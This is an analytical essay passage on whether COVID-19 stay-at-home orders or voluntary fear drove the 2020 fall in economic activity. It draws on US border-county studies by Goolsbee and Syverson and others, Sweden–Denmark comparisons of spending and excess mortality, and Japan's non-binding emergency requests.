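People in neighbouring places have much the same fears and hear much the same news, so comparing places under different rules can show what an order added. The Quad Cities, on the Mississippi, are an example. Moline and Rock Island are in Illinois, which issued a stay-at-home order on 20 March 2020. Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, never had one. If the order itself kept people out of shops, visits should have fallen further in Moline than in Davenport.

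In *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) compared visits to businesses in neighbouring counties across the United States, some under government orders and some not. Visits fell by about 60 per cent from the beginning of March to mid-April, but businesses under an order had only about 7 per cent fewer visits than similar businesses nearby without one.

### The visits and the orders

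The visit counts came from SafeGraph, a company that collected location data from almost 45 million American phones, about a tenth of all devices. The weekly counts cover more than 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries from 1 March to 16 May 2020 and exclude visits by employees. Goolsbee and Syverson kept industries whose customers usually come in person, such as shops, restaurants and barbers, and dropped factories and non-profit organisations.

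Nearly every industry lost customers. According to Goolsbee and Syverson's June 2020 working paper, theatres lost 99 per cent of their visits and supermarkets lost almost half, even though the orders let people go out for food. Some customers probably shopped less often and bought more each time, which phone data can't show.

Many of the worst-hit counties issued orders before their states did, so Goolsbee and Syverson also looked up the dates of county and city orders. When they put local and state orders into the same regression, the state orders had no separate effect.

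### How the estimate shrinks from 71 log points to 7

The regression has this form:

log(visits) = store effect + zone-and-week effect + β × order + γ × deaths + error

The outcome is the natural logarithm of a business's average daily visits in a given week. The store effect is that business's usual level of traffic, so the regression compares each business with itself. The zone-and-week effect takes a separate value each week for every commuting zone, a group of counties linked by people travelling to work. It accounts for anything that affected the whole zone that week, including shared fear. "Order" is 1 if the business's county was under a stay-at-home order that week and 0 otherwise. "Deaths" is the county's cumulative COVID-19 deaths, on a scale that behaves like a logarithm but is defined at zero.

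β is the difference an order makes once the other terms have accounted for what they can. Some of the evidence for it comes from places like the Quad Cities, where one side never had an order. The rest comes from differences in timing, as on the border between Illinois and Wisconsin, which waited until the following week.

Economists often give such results in log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm. Small changes are nearly the same in log points as in per cent, but large ones differ. The 60 per cent fall in visits, for example, is about 90 log points.

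| What the regression includes | Estimated effect of an order, log points | In per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Store effects only | −71 | −51 |
| Store effects and local deaths | −55 | −42 |
| Store effects, local deaths and zone-and-week effects | −7.6 | −7 |

The coefficients come from Goolsbee and Syverson's working paper. The first row is misleading in the same way as the before-and-after comparison by Moreland and colleagues, because visits had collapsed before most orders began. The last row compares businesses in the same commuting zone and week. Its margin of error runs from about 5 to 9 per cent.

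Suppose, with invented numbers, that a barber in Davenport, where there is no order, goes from 100 customers a week to 43, and a barber in Moline, where there is one, goes from 100 to 40. The order accounts for 3 of the Moline barber's 60 lost customers, since the Davenport barber lost 57 without one. Those 3 are 7 per cent of the 43 who would still have come without the order.

Goolsbee and Syverson write that legal restrictions explain 7 of the 60 percentage points, but the 7 per cent is a share of the visits that remained, not of normal visits. For the Moline barber, the order accounts for 3 of the 60 points, or a twentieth. On a logarithmic scale, where the two effects sum to the total, it accounts for 7.6 of about 90 log points, or a twelfth. If the order had come first, while the barber still had 100 customers, the same 7 per cent would have been 7 customers. The order's share in percentage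 points therefore depends on which cause comes first, though it is small on all of these calculations.

This comparison assumes that, without the order, visits would have changed in the same way in neighbouring counties. Goolsbee and Syverson found that in the weeks before each order, visits fell almost identically in the counties about to issue one and in neighbours that were not. This is good evidence for the assumption, but it can't rule out that some counties issued orders just as their residents became more alarmed than the people next door. In that case, the true effect would be smaller than 7 per cent.

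### Checks on the estimate

The working paper's estimate hardly changes with the type of border. It is 6.8 log points in commuting zones where one side never had an order and 8.0 in the other zones.

In the published article, visits fell by 7.4 per cent when governments imposed orders and rose by a similar 6.8 per cent when they repealed them. A governor could therefore repeal an order without bringing back most of the lost customers.

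Goolsbee and Syverson later repeated the analysis for two more periods. From 18 May to 16 August 2020, when many states lifted their orders, they compared businesses in 303 counties and found an effect of 7.7 per cent. From 5 October 2020 to 3 January 2021, when California, Pennsylvania and several other states brought back restrictions, they used 221 counties and found 8.9 per cent. The winter figure is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of legal orders and official advice to stay at home, and because the dates came mostly from state rather than local records. Even so, the estimates were nearly the same in all three periods, despite different levels of infection.

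Customers could also have distorted the comparison by changing when or where they shopped. The published article finds that people made extra visits in the week before an order, perhaps to get a haircut while they still could. This rush made the later fall look larger. With the rush excluded, the order reduced visits by about 5.6 per cent.

If people in Moline had driven to Davenport for haircuts, the order would seem to have reduced visits when it had only moved them. Goolsbee and Syverson found no increase in the average distance customers travelled, though this check is weaker in places like the Quad Cities, where crossing a bridge may add little to a trip. But any such shifting would exaggerate the effect of an order, so it can't explain why the estimate is so low.

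### The evidence that the rest was fear

A small effect of orders doesn't show that fear kept people away. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore also looked at whether customers avoided busier businesses, as people afraid of infection have reason to do. They ranked businesses within each state and industry by their traffic in January. By mid-April the busiest fifth had lost over 70 per cent of their visits, and the quietest fifth only about 45 per cent.

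Online shopping doesn't explain the pattern, because the pattern was even stronger in industries such as hairdressing and car repair. The season doesn't explain it either, since visits in the same weeks of 2019 showed nothing similar. But stay-at-home orders also moved customers from large businesses to small ones. Either the orders made people more afraid of crowds, or people have other reasons for choosing small shops when they are supposed to stay at home. The shift is good evidence of fear, but it doesn't show how much of that fear government action caused.

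Visits also fell further in counties with more deaths, even within the same commuting zone and week. If this relationship held nationally, the rise in deaths would correspond to a fall in visits of around 30 per cent, half of the total fall. That extrapolation is shaky because the national fall began before most places had any deaths. A county with many deaths also probably differed from its neighbours in other ways, such as how many of its offices had closed.

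Alexander and Karger (2020), in *Do stay-at-home orders cause people to stay at home?*, found no sudden change in movement or spending around a county's first death. They suggest that news coverage concentrated on national hotspots, so residents may hardly have noticed a local death. This makes it less likely that first deaths changed behaviour as much as Cronin and Evans's figures imply. Visits could still have fallen gradually as a local outbreak got worse.

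### Closures that moved customers

The orders had a small effect on average but much larger effects on particular businesses. In the working paper, orders closing restaurants and bars cut visits to them by 29 log points, or about a quarter, compared with other businesses, while visits to food shops rose by 27 log points. Orders against "nonessential" businesses cut visits to them by 38 log points, or nearly a third, and customers shifted towards essential ones.

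These gains and losses partly cancel when one adds up all visits. For an economist who wants to know how much commerce a law destroyed, the total is what matters. For someone interested in infection it may not be, as Goolsbee and Syverson acknowledge. If an evening in a bar is more dangerous than a trip to the grocer, a law that replaces one with the other can slow the virus without reducing the number of visits at all. (Whether phone records can measure infection risk is the subject of a later section.)

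### Studies that found a larger effect

Alexander and Karger compared counties nationwide whose orders began on different dates. Within two days of an order, people travelled 6 per cent less and made 7 per cent fewer visits to nonessential businesses. The first version of their paper, *Do Stay-at-Home Orders Cause People to Stay at Home?*, put the fall in movement at 9 to 13 per cent.

The revised figures are somewhat larger than Goolsbee and Syverson's, although they look the same. Alexander and Karger measured movement as a percentage of its pre-pandemic level, so their 7 per cent corresponds to 7 of the Moline barber's original 100 customers, not 3. They conclude that orders explain 15 to 20 per cent of the fall in movement.

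They found a bigger effect on revenue, which fell by about 16 per cent at small businesses within two days of an order. They calculated that orders explain a quarter of the revenue lost by small restaurants and half of that lost by other small businesses. Spending fell by more than visits did, probably because some customers who still went out bought less. Some of the money small businesses lost also went to other companies instead. By mid-April, sales at the small businesses were 37 per cent lower than a year earlier, while spending at a sample of large companies, including Amazon and Walmart, was 9 per cent higher.

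Chen, Zhuo and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Estimation of Stay-at-Home Orders on SARS-CoV-2 Transmission*, followed 10 million phones and measured how far each travelled in a day. Average movement had fallen by 70 per cent by the end of April. They estimate that stay-at-home orders cut movement by 16 per cent, and they call this a quarter of the decline. That share has the same problem as the "7 out of 60", because the 16 per cent applies to movement that other causes had already reduced. On a logarithmic scale the share is closer to a seventh. All the legal measures together, including school and restaurant closures, cut movement by 31 per cent, about twice the effect of the stay-at-home orders alone.

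The effect of the orders also varied by type of place. In *Total shutdowns, targeted restrictions, or individual responsibility*, the published version of their 2020 study, Cronin and Evans (2021) sorted places by infection risk. Stay-at-home orders explain only 2 to 7 per cent of the fall in visits to the riskiest places, such as bars, restaurants and churches. They explain 10 to 16 per cent for offices, nonessential shops and outdoor venues, and a quarter for essential shops. The orders had less effect on the riskiest places because people had mostly stopped going to them by the time the orders came.

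Cronin and Evans also changed some of their conclusions between the 2020 version and the published one. Emergency declarations at first accounted for a noticeable part of the fall in most kinds of visit, but in the published version their effect is gone within two weeks. The private share of the rise in staying home all day went from 27 per cent to at least 40 per cent. Both changes make the official share smaller. When causes arrive within days of one another, the estimated share of each clearly depends a great deal on the details of the model.

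In *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19*, Chetty, Friedman and Stepner (2020) used records of card spending, business revenue and payrolls. Like Goolsbee and Syverson, they found that state shutdowns and reopenings had modest effects on economic activity. Spending fell most among people in high-income areas and on services that require physical contact, such as hotels and restaurants. Lost income is therefore an unlikely cause of the fall, which they attribute mainly to health concerns.

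Studies of employment tend to find a larger role for the orders. Baek, McCrory and colleagues (2020) estimate that stay-at-home orders caused about 4 million of the 17 million new claims for unemployment benefit between 14 March and 4 April, or nearly a quarter. Gupta, Montenovo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of social distancing policy on labor market outcomes*, found that the employment rate fell by 1.7 percentage points for every ten extra days of a state order. At that rate, employment in a state with a 20-day order would fall by 3.4 points, compared with a national fall of about 12 points.

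An earlier version of that study attributed 60 per cent of the fall in employment to state distancing policies. Goolsbee and Syverson point out that it couldn't rule out job losses that began before the policies did. The 60 per cent also covers more kinds of policy than stay-at-home orders, so it is not directly comparable with Goolsbee and Syverson's result. Employment may also respond differently from visits. A restaurant that has lost half its customers may keep its waiters for a few weeks in the hope that the customers return, then lay them all off when the government closes the dining room.

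Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2020), in *The Cost of the Covid-19 Crisis*, disagree most clearly. They surveyed more than 10,000 people, compared areas that locked down at different times, and concluded that lockdowns can account for much of the decline in both employment and consumer spending. Goolsbee and Syverson object that the study measured lockdown from survey answers rather than legal records. This is a serious weakness, because a person who has stopped going out may be more likely to report being under lockdown, whatever the law is. The estimated effect of orders would then include some voluntary distancing.

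| Study | What it measured | Share of the fall due to stay-at-home orders |
|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson | Visits to businesses, neighbouring counties | About a tenth |
| Alexander and Karger | Movement | 15–20% |
| Alexander and Karger | Small-business revenue | A quarter for restaurants, half for others |
| Cronin and Evans | Visits by type of place, and staying home all day | 2–25% |
| Chen and colleagues | Distance travelled | About a quarter |
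| Baek and colleagues | New unemployment claims | About a quarter |

The table gives the shares as published, and they were not all calculated the same way. In every row except small-business revenue outside restaurants, the orders account for a quarter of the fall or less. The surveys by Coibion and colleagues are the main exception among the American studies, but they also have the least reliable measure of lockdown.

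Comparisons between countries could in principle capture effects that spread across a whole nation, but their results have been less stable. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, studied economic growth in 42 countries during the first three quarters of 2020. Death rates had an important role when they compared countries with one another, but the strictness of lockdown mattered more when they followed each country over time. One difficulty, according to *The stock market and NO2 emissions effects of COVID‐19 around the world*, is that much of the change in a country's restrictions is predictable. People and companies may react to a lockdown before it begins, which makes part of its effect look voluntary.

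### What the border comparison leaves out

*Japan’s voluntary lockdown* cites the American studies as evidence that legally binding measures did not cause the change in behaviour, which is a stronger claim than a border comparison can support.

One reason the border comparison can understate an order's effect is that an order can alarm people it does not bind. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households may treat any lockdown as a sign of how severe the outbreak is. Suppose the Illinois order cut visits in Moline by 15 per cent, 7 because of the rule itself and 8 because it alarmed people, and that it alarmed people in Davenport just as much. The border comparison would put the order's effect at about 7 per cent and attribute the rest to fear shared across the zone.

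An order can also reduce visits across the border more directly. Illinois's order told people in Moline to stay at home, including on days when they would otherwise have shopped in Davenport, Iowa. Goolsbee and Syverson classified each visit by the location of the business, not the customer's home. If the order kept Illinois customers out of Iowa shops, it reduced visits on both sides of the river and narrowed the difference between them. They call their estimate an upper bound because customers might cross the border to avoid an order, but fewer cross-border shopping trips and the previous effect would both lower the estimate.

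The fall in visits to essential shops suggests that the orders worked partly as warnings. If so, people just across the county line probably took some notice of them too.

Chen and colleagues divided people by how their neighbourhoods had voted in 2016. In the national comparison, orders cut movement by 21 per cent among likely Clinton voters and by 9 per cent among likely Trump voters. When they compared people on opposite sides of a county boundary within the same square of 150 by 150 kilometres, the effects fell to 14 and 3 per cent. The estimates should fall like this if neighbours react to each other's orders, because a border comparison then misses part of the effect. They should also fall if the national estimates included the effect of regional differences in fear. The data don't show which explanation is right, so the true effect could lie anywhere between the two sets of figures.

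Even the national comparison would miss any alarm that California's order caused in every state at once. Baek and colleagues face a similar problem with jobs, because an order that closes businesses in one state can eliminate jobs in other states that sell to those businesses. They built a separate economic model to work out when a difference between states can approximate the national effect.

The places without stay-at-home orders also had other laws. Iowa never ordered its residents to stay at home, but it did ban dining in restaurants, so Davenport restaurants lost their seated customers by law. Restaurants across the river in Illinois lost theirs too, and a simple comparison of the two sides wrongly counts this shared loss as voluntary.

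Cronin and Evans found that a measure's estimated effect can depend on what follows it. In the 455 counties that never had a stay-at-home order, which they analysed separately, a ban on restaurant dining cut restaurant visits by about 10 per cent after four to six days and 20 per cent after three and a half weeks. In counties with an order, which often came about nine days after the restaurant ban, the ban's estimated effects were 4 and 7 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. The samples are small and the counties differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the effects of two measures can overlap, so that each measure appears to do less when both are in force.

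Goolsbee and Syverson therefore measured what a stay-at-home order added to everything already in place, including school closures, federal advice, office closures and widespread fear. Their 7 per cent is a good estimate of what a governor could have expected from adding an order at that point. Because nobody observed an American county in April 2020 without any government action, it is a poor estimate of what all levels of government had achieved by then.

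The border comparison is an even poorer guide to the cost of delay. Visits were already falling when the first American orders began, so it includes no example of the early action that critics wanted. Alexander and Karger found signs that later orders had smaller effects than earlier ones, perhaps because more people were already staying at home, though their estimates are imprecise. An order at the beginning of March would have come when restaurants were full and shops were busy, so it could have prevented far more contact than one at the end of the month. It might also have met more resistance from people who did not yet see any danger.

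## Sweden: recommendations in place of a lockdown

The American border studies compared counties that shared a national emergency, school closures and presidential advice. Sweden allows a comparison between whole countries. In the spring of 2020, its restaurants, shopping centres and schools for younger children stayed open while Denmark closed its own. Swedes still cut much of their normal spending and travel. Many more Swedes died in the first wave than Danes, Norwegians or Finns, but by the end of 2022 Sweden's cumulative death toll was no longer unusually high.

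### Recommendations and binding rules

Sweden had few binding rules in spring 2020, according to *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021), a report by Sweden's Corona Commission, the official inquiry into the country's response. The government banned gatherings of more than 500 people from 12 March and of more than 50 from 29 March. It banned visits to care homes from 1 April and, under an EU agreement, restricted entry to the country. On 13 March it passed an ordinance that allowed remote teaching, and four days later the Public Health Agency asked but did not at first require upper secondary schools, adult education and universities to switch to it.

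*Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle* (Seing, Stefánsdóttir and colleagues, 2021) lists the measures that Sweden and Denmark adopted between March and October 2020. Swedish police could break up gatherings over the size limit, but nobody faced a penalty for ignoring the advice on travel, distance or working from home.

| March 2020 | Sweden | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Public gatherings | Limit of 500, then 50 | Limit of ten from 18 March |
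| Schools for younger children | Open | Closed |
| Upper secondary schools and universities | Agency asks for remote teaching | Closed |
| Restaurants and bars | Open, table service only | Takeaway only |
| Shopping malls, hairdressers, gyms | Open | Closed |
| Working from home | Recommended from 16 March | Urged from 11 March; most public offices closed |
| Staying at home | Advice to stay in if ill and, for over-70s, to limit contact | Advice to everyone |

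Since neither country issued a stay-at-home order, a comparison between them measures the effect of closing schools, restaurants and hairdressers.

Seing and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the two states work. Danish ministers direct their health authorities, while Swedish agencies have considerable legal independence, so the Public Health Agency led the response and mostly issued advice. The Swedish constitution also doesn't provide for a peacetime state of emergency. These legal differences make the comparison more useful, because they suggest that Sweden stayed open for reasons unrelated to how bad its outbreak was.

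The Commission cites phone data showing that Swedes moved around less even before the agency called on them to work from home and avoid unnecessary travel. Its conclusion that people changed their behaviour without any advice may be too strong, because on 10 March the agency had raised its assessment of the risk of spread within Sweden from moderate to very high, and the government had advised people who felt ill to stay at home. A healthy person who cancelled a dinner two days later had not been told to, but had probably heard an official warning.

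### Card payments in Sweden and Denmark

In *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020) used the accounts of about 860,000 customers of Danske Bank, which operates in both countries. They totalled daily card payments, cash withdrawals, mobile payments and online invoices until 5 April 2020, and compared them with spending a year earlier.

Danish spending was 2.9 per cent above the comparison level before the shutdown of 11 March and 25.9 per cent below it afterwards, a fall of 28.7 points. Swedish spending went from 1.3 per cent above to 23.5 per cent below, a fall of 24.8 points. The difference of 3.9 points is the estimated effect of the Danish closures, about a seventh of the Danish fall. It equals about 5 per cent of the spending that would have remained without closures, not far from the 7 per cent that Goolsbee and Syverson found for visits at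 American county borders.

Sweden and Denmark were similar in the ways that matter most for this estimate. Both outbreaks took off in the last week of February, and Google searches for "cough", "fever" and "sick" began rising at the same time in both countries. Both governments paid companies to keep staff on. Swedes did less than 1 per cent of their card spending in Denmark, so Danish closures can't have directly reduced Swedish spending much.

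Denmark's closures could have added to the fall in Sweden by alarming people there. The Danish prime minister announced the shutdown on television, and Swedes had good reason to notice when a neighbouring country closed its schools. If so, the comparison between the two countries understates the effect of the closures, as at the American county borders. The Swedish fall also includes the response to Sweden's own advice and its limit on gatherings, so it doesn't show how much people would have cut back if their government had done nothing.

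The averages combine opposite effects on the young and the old. Among people aged 18 to 29, spending fell by about 10 percentage points more in Denmark than in Sweden. Among those over 70, it fell by about 5 points less in Denmark, even though more businesses were closed there. Older Danes spent somewhat less than older Swedes at hairdressers and restaurants, which Denmark had closed by law, but more in shops and on public transport.

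Andersen and colleagues think that the closures kept young people apart, which made infection rarer and shops safer for the old. This is plausible, but the data end less than four weeks after the shutdown, and death rates in the two countries only began to diverge about halfway through that period, so older Danes may have felt safer before they were. Another possible reason is that Sweden specifically told people over 70 to limit their contacts. Older Swedes gave up more than older Danes. Young Swedes, who risked little themselves but could infect others, gave up less than young Danes.

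Deaths in Denmark and Sweden differed far more than spending did. By August 2020 Denmark had had about 200 excess deaths (deaths above the number normally expected) and Sweden about 5,500, according to ProMarket's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020). Sweden therefore had about 15 times as many per head, although this ratio is unstable because the Danish number is small. Deaths attributed to COVID-19 are a steadier measure. *The aftermath of COVID-19* (Burström, Hemström and colleagues, 2024) reports that between March and June Sweden's death rate from the disease was five times Denmark's and ten times Norway's or Finland's.

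The closures can't explain the whole difference. Denmark tested more people, and the virus may have been more widespread in Sweden early on. Stockholm's schools had their winter break in the last week of February, when many families went skiing in Italy and Austria. The Corona Commission reports that European regions with a break in that week had appreciably more excess deaths in the spring than regions with breaks in other weeks. Care homes also mattered a great deal. About 90 per cent of the Swedes who died in the early phase were over 70, and half of those lived in nursing homes. A background study for the Commission suggests that staff rather than relatives brought the virus in, so the ban on visits may have had little effect.

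Burström and colleagues cite a study comparing Sweden with Denmark, which found that only a small part of the excess deaths was explained by more frail old people having survived a mild winter in Sweden. Some commentators had argued that this was the explanation.

### What a lockdown might have changed

Several researchers have tried to estimate how Sweden would have fared with a lockdown by constructing a synthetic control, a weighted average of countries that did lock down. Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021), in *The lockdown effect*, started with 13 western European countries and chose weights that made the average resemble Sweden as closely as possible in population, age, urbanisation and the growth of known infections. They matched infections over the 13 days after each country passed one known case per million people, before any of those countries had locked down. The best match was 30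 per cent Denmark, 26 per cent the Netherlands, 25 per cent Finland, 15 per cent Norway and 4 per cent Spain.

If, without a lockdown, this blend would have continued to resemble Sweden, any later gap between the two is the lockdown's effect. On that assumption, a nine-week lockdown from 15 March would have cut Sweden's known infections up to 1 September by 75 per cent and its deaths by 48 per cent.

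Known infections depend on testing, so Born and colleagues also made a blend that matched Sweden's early deaths. It was 57 per cent Belgium, and nearly all the rest was Portugal and Finland. This blend implied that a lockdown would have reduced infections by 27 per cent and deaths by 38 per cent. Their summary reports reductions of 75 per cent in infections and 38 per cent in deaths, but the infection figure comes from their other blend.

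They then left out the most heavily weighted countries one at a time. The table includes the versions that most changed the estimate for deaths.

| Blend matched on | Country left out | Change in infections | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | None | −75% | −48% |
| Infections | Finland | −77% | −82% |
| Infections | Netherlands | −75% | −26% |
| Deaths | None | −27% | −38% |
| Deaths | Belgium | −53% | −71% |

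Leaving out Finland lowered the number of deaths in the blend from about 3,000 to 1,100, even though Finland had few deaths, because the other countries' weights changed too. Several quite different blends can match 13 days of early case counts about equally well and then have very different numbers of deaths by September.

In every version of the analysis, a lockdown reduces deaths by at least a quarter. When Born and colleagues repeated the comparison for each of the other countries, none differed from its blend as clearly as Sweden did. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size. But the method can't correct for differences that early case counts missed. If skiers had brought more undetected infections to Sweden than to the countries in its blend, some of the deaths attributed to the lack of a lockdown were due to those extra infections.

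The word "lockdown" also means something different in the two blends. The first consists almost entirely of countries that closed businesses and limited gatherings but mostly advised people to stay home rather than ordering them to. The second is mostly Belgium, which issued a stay-at-home order.

Born and colleagues also found, using Google's phone location records, that people in Sweden and in the first blend began to travel less and go less often to work, shops and restaurants before the date of the lockdown. Movement then fell further in the blend. Infections took three to four weeks to diverge visibly, which they attribute partly to voluntary distancing and partly to the delay between infection and a positive test. They think Swedes cut back too little because they took less account of the infection externality, the danger to others. A lockdown would have caused a small extra economic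 loss, lowering annual growth by about 1.6 percentage points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, when Swedish growth was already 9 points lower than in 2019.

Other studies using synthetic controls also find that a lockdown would have saved lives. *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* estimates that a lockdown would have led to 47 per cent fewer COVID-19 deaths by the end of June, or 43 per cent after adjusting for Sweden's broad definition of a COVID-19 death. It also cites Cho's lower estimate of 25 per cent fewer excess deaths by mid-June. In *The unseen toll*, Ege, Mellace and Menon (2023) find that a lockdown could have prevented up to about 4,400 of the 46,554 deaths from all causes in Sweden between the end of February and the end of September. The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than agreement among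 independent studies would be, because they share a method and probably rely on many of the same countries.

Andersson, in *Voluntary or mandatory restrictions*, reaches a different conclusion from European data for 2020. He finds that people distanced more where infections were higher, that additional restrictions reduced excess deaths only slightly, and that their economic cost rose quickly. But governments tighten restrictions when an outbreak gets worse, so strict rules coincide with many deaths, which makes the rules look less effective in such comparisons than they are.

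Swedish infections eventually fell without a stay-at-home order. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and found that infections in Sweden turned down in broader waves with several peaks. This decline is hard to reconcile with models in which lockdowns ended the first wave. In one of those models, Sweden's last measure was coded as if it were a lockdown. The decline shows that advice, fear and a few rules were enough to bring R below 1. But they may have done so later, or by a smaller margin, than closures would have, and a smaller margin means more infections during the decline.

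### Why the verdict depends on the period and the baseline

*Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality* (2025) puts Sweden's excess deaths in the first wave at about 5,600 (range 5,100 to 6,000). At times in spring 2020, Sweden had one of the highest death rates in Europe, but over 2020 and 2021 it had one of the lowest rates of excess mortality, according to the final report by Sweden's Corona Commission (2022). The ranking changed largely because the virus reached other countries later. Hungary, for example, had about 600 fewer deaths than expected in the first wave but about 33,000 excess deaths over its first pandemic year.

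The Nordic comparison changes similarly. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) compared weekly deaths with the trend of the previous ten years, adjusting for differences in age and sex. Only Sweden had clear excess mortality in 2020, but by 2022 it had the least of the four countries.

| | Excess per 100,000, 2020 | Excess per 100,000, 2020–2022 | Deaths above 2015–2019 average, 2020–2022 | Deaths above official projections, 2020–2022 | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 to end of 2023 |
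|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 75 | 117 | 4.4% | 4.2% | 257 |
| Denmark | 1 | 86 | 6.6% | 4.3% | 162 |
| Norway | 6 | 121 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 106 |
| Finland | 15 | 190 | 9.4% | 8.2% | 206 |

The first two columns come from Forthun and colleagues and the others from Burström and colleagues. Sweden ranks best of the four in the third and fourth columns, second best in the second, and worst in the first and last.

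Much of the disagreement over excess deaths in 2020 to 2022 comes from the choice of baseline, the number of deaths expected without a pandemic. The simplest baseline is the average of the five previous years. But Denmark's population was ageing, so it would have had more deaths in 2022 than in 2017 even without the virus. Using official population projections, which allow for ageing, reduces Denmark's excess by a third, from about 10,500 deaths to 7,000. Sweden's excess hardly changes, at 11,900 by one method and 11,500 by the other.

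Forthun and colleagues also assumed that death rates would have kept falling as they had since 2010, and on that basis they estimated a lower excess for Denmark than for Sweden. But Denmark's excess could be anything from −17 to 190 per 100,000 and Sweden's from −6 to 240, so the data don't establish which country did better over the three years. With a shorter baseline of five years, the estimated excess falls in all four countries. Unusual years affect a short baseline more, and both Sweden and Denmark had unusually few deaths in 2019.

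A different baseline for expected deaths can even eliminate Sweden's excess. *Public health authorities in Germany during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a 2026 article that strongly criticises restrictions, cites a figure of 3.5 per cent fewer deaths than expected in Sweden by mid-2023, the best result in Europe. Burström and colleagues find that deaths were more than 4 per cent above the expected number by the end of 2022, and the extra six months can't account for a difference that large.

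Other recent work supports a middle position. *Epidemiological outcomes and policy implementation in the Nordic countries*, published in 2025, concludes that Sweden may have lost time and control at first but did as well as its neighbours or better in the long run, though it acknowledges that estimates differ. *Changes in 1‐year relative survival of patients with cancer*, from 2026, cites Human Mortality Database figures for excess deaths up to the end of 2023, which were lowest in Denmark, at 3 per cent, and highest in Finland and Iceland, at 7 per cent.

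Extending the period further creates new problems. *Excess all-cause mortality in Norway in 2024*, published in 2025, found that Norway still had significant excess mortality in 2023 and 2024. Researchers at Norway's public health institute dispute how it presents Norwegian mortality (Knudsen, Forthun and colleagues, *A debatable representation of all-cause mortality in Norway in 2024*, 2026). Whoever is right, deaths in 2024 are very weak evidence on whether Sweden should have closed its restaurants in March 2020.

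The three-year totals also count a death in April 2020 the same as one in December 2022. *Sweden’s excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media* found that 60 per cent of Sweden's excess deaths came in 2020, while 80 per cent of Norway's came in 2022 and none in 2020. If Sweden's excess deaths had followed Norway's timing, about 7,000 of the Swedes who died in 2020 would have survived that year, and many would have lived long enough to be vaccinated.

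Some of those people were very frail and might have died in 2021 or 2022 anyway, which would help explain why Sweden had so few excess deaths later. The reverse may have happened in Denmark and Norway, where fewer people than expected died in the winter of 2020–21 and more than expected from the middle of 2021. The totals over the longer period therefore suggest that part of the neighbours' early advantage was a delay in deaths. The benefit to the people whose deaths were delayed depends on the length of the delay, which excess mortality doesn't measure.

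Sweden's policy changed during the period too. In the autumn of 2020 the government limited gatherings to eight people and banned evening sales of alcohol in restaurants, and in January 2021 a new law gave it wider powers to impose restrictions. Burström and colleagues cite a study in which an index of government measures was clearly lower for Sweden than for its neighbours in March and April 2020, but similar to Norway's and Finland's over March to June as a whole. Sweden's policy differed mainly in the first weeks, so the first wave provides the best evidence on that difference.

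### The Corona Commission's conclusions

In its final report, the Commission criticises the government for acting late but calls Sweden's reliance on advice "fundamentally correct", because people kept more of their freedom. It also supports the decision to keep schools for younger children open. It doubts that long or repeated lockdowns are necessary, since many countries that used them had worse results than Sweden.

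But the Commission concludes that the measures were too few and came too late. It says the government should have temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centres, hairdressers, swimming pools and other indoor gathering places in mid-March. Denmark closed largely the same places on 18 March. The Commission also says the government should have asked people returning from winter holidays to stay at home for at least seven days, and banned entry to the country by mid-March. It finds it remarkable that gatherings were not limited to 50 people until 29 March.

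The government and the Public Health Agency had hoped to protect older people while the virus spread among everyone else. The Commission found that they had no workable plan for this, and argues that the lack of one made it more urgent to slow the spread overall. Early closures would also have given more time to learn about the virus. The agency wanted evidence that a measure worked before recommending it. The Commission thinks the agency should have acted like the fire service, which sends enough engines for a large fire and recalls some if the fire turns out to be small.

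Private caution could not make up for some of the failures. In April the government set a target of 100,000 tests a week, but Sweden reached it only in September, partly because regional and national authorities argued about who should pay. The official advice was also often vague. Officials asked restaurant guests to keep "a sensible distance" and travellers to think about whether their trip was necessary, when they could have recommended two metres and told people to stay at home over Easter.

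The Commission knew that Swedes had reduced their movements before officials asked them to, but it still held the government ultimately responsible for acting late. These positions are consistent because, although people had done a great deal to protect themselves, infections were still spreading rapidly in March, and the government could have slowed them with short closures.

### Japan's requests without penalties

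Japan's government also relied on requests. On 7 April 2020 it declared a state of emergency in Tokyo and six other prefectures, and on 16 April it extended it to all 47. The prime minister asked people to reduce their contacts by at least 70 per cent. The police didn't stop anyone for being outside, and individuals faced no fines. Daily new infections in Tokyo fell from a peak of 209 to two on 23 May.

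In *Japan's voluntary lockdown*, Tsutomu Watanabe and Tomoyoshi Yabu used location records from about 78 million phones to estimate how many people left residential areas during the day, compared with January. To isolate the effect of the request, they compared prefectures under the emergency with those not yet under it, much as the American studies compared counties. The request reduced outings by 8.5 per cent, slightly more than legally binding orders reduced shop visits in the United States.

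At the peak on 1 May, Tokyo residents were making 55 per cent fewer outings than in January. Watanabe and Yabu attribute 7 percentage points of this fall to the emergency request and 5 to school closures. They attribute the other 42 or so to information, with 12 from infections in Tokyo and 30 from news that reached the whole country. The government's requests therefore account for about a quarter of the fall.

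The "information" share includes what people learned from the government. When the emergency was extended to the rest of Japan on 16 April, nothing changed legally in Tokyo, but the weekly reduction in outings there grew from 50 to 55 per cent. In a version of the model that estimates the effect of announcements separately, school closures and the request reduced outings by about 18 points, and the two declarations reduced them by a further 11 in every prefecture, including those not covered. By these figures, official action accounts for roughly half of Tokyo's fall rather than a quarter. The estimate is rough because the model averages over the whole country, but the share attributed to the government depends heavily on whether its warnings count as official action or as information.

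People also went out less in response to news, without being asked to. Outings across Japan fell in early February, when the authorities quarantined the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* at Yokohama after finding infected passengers on board.

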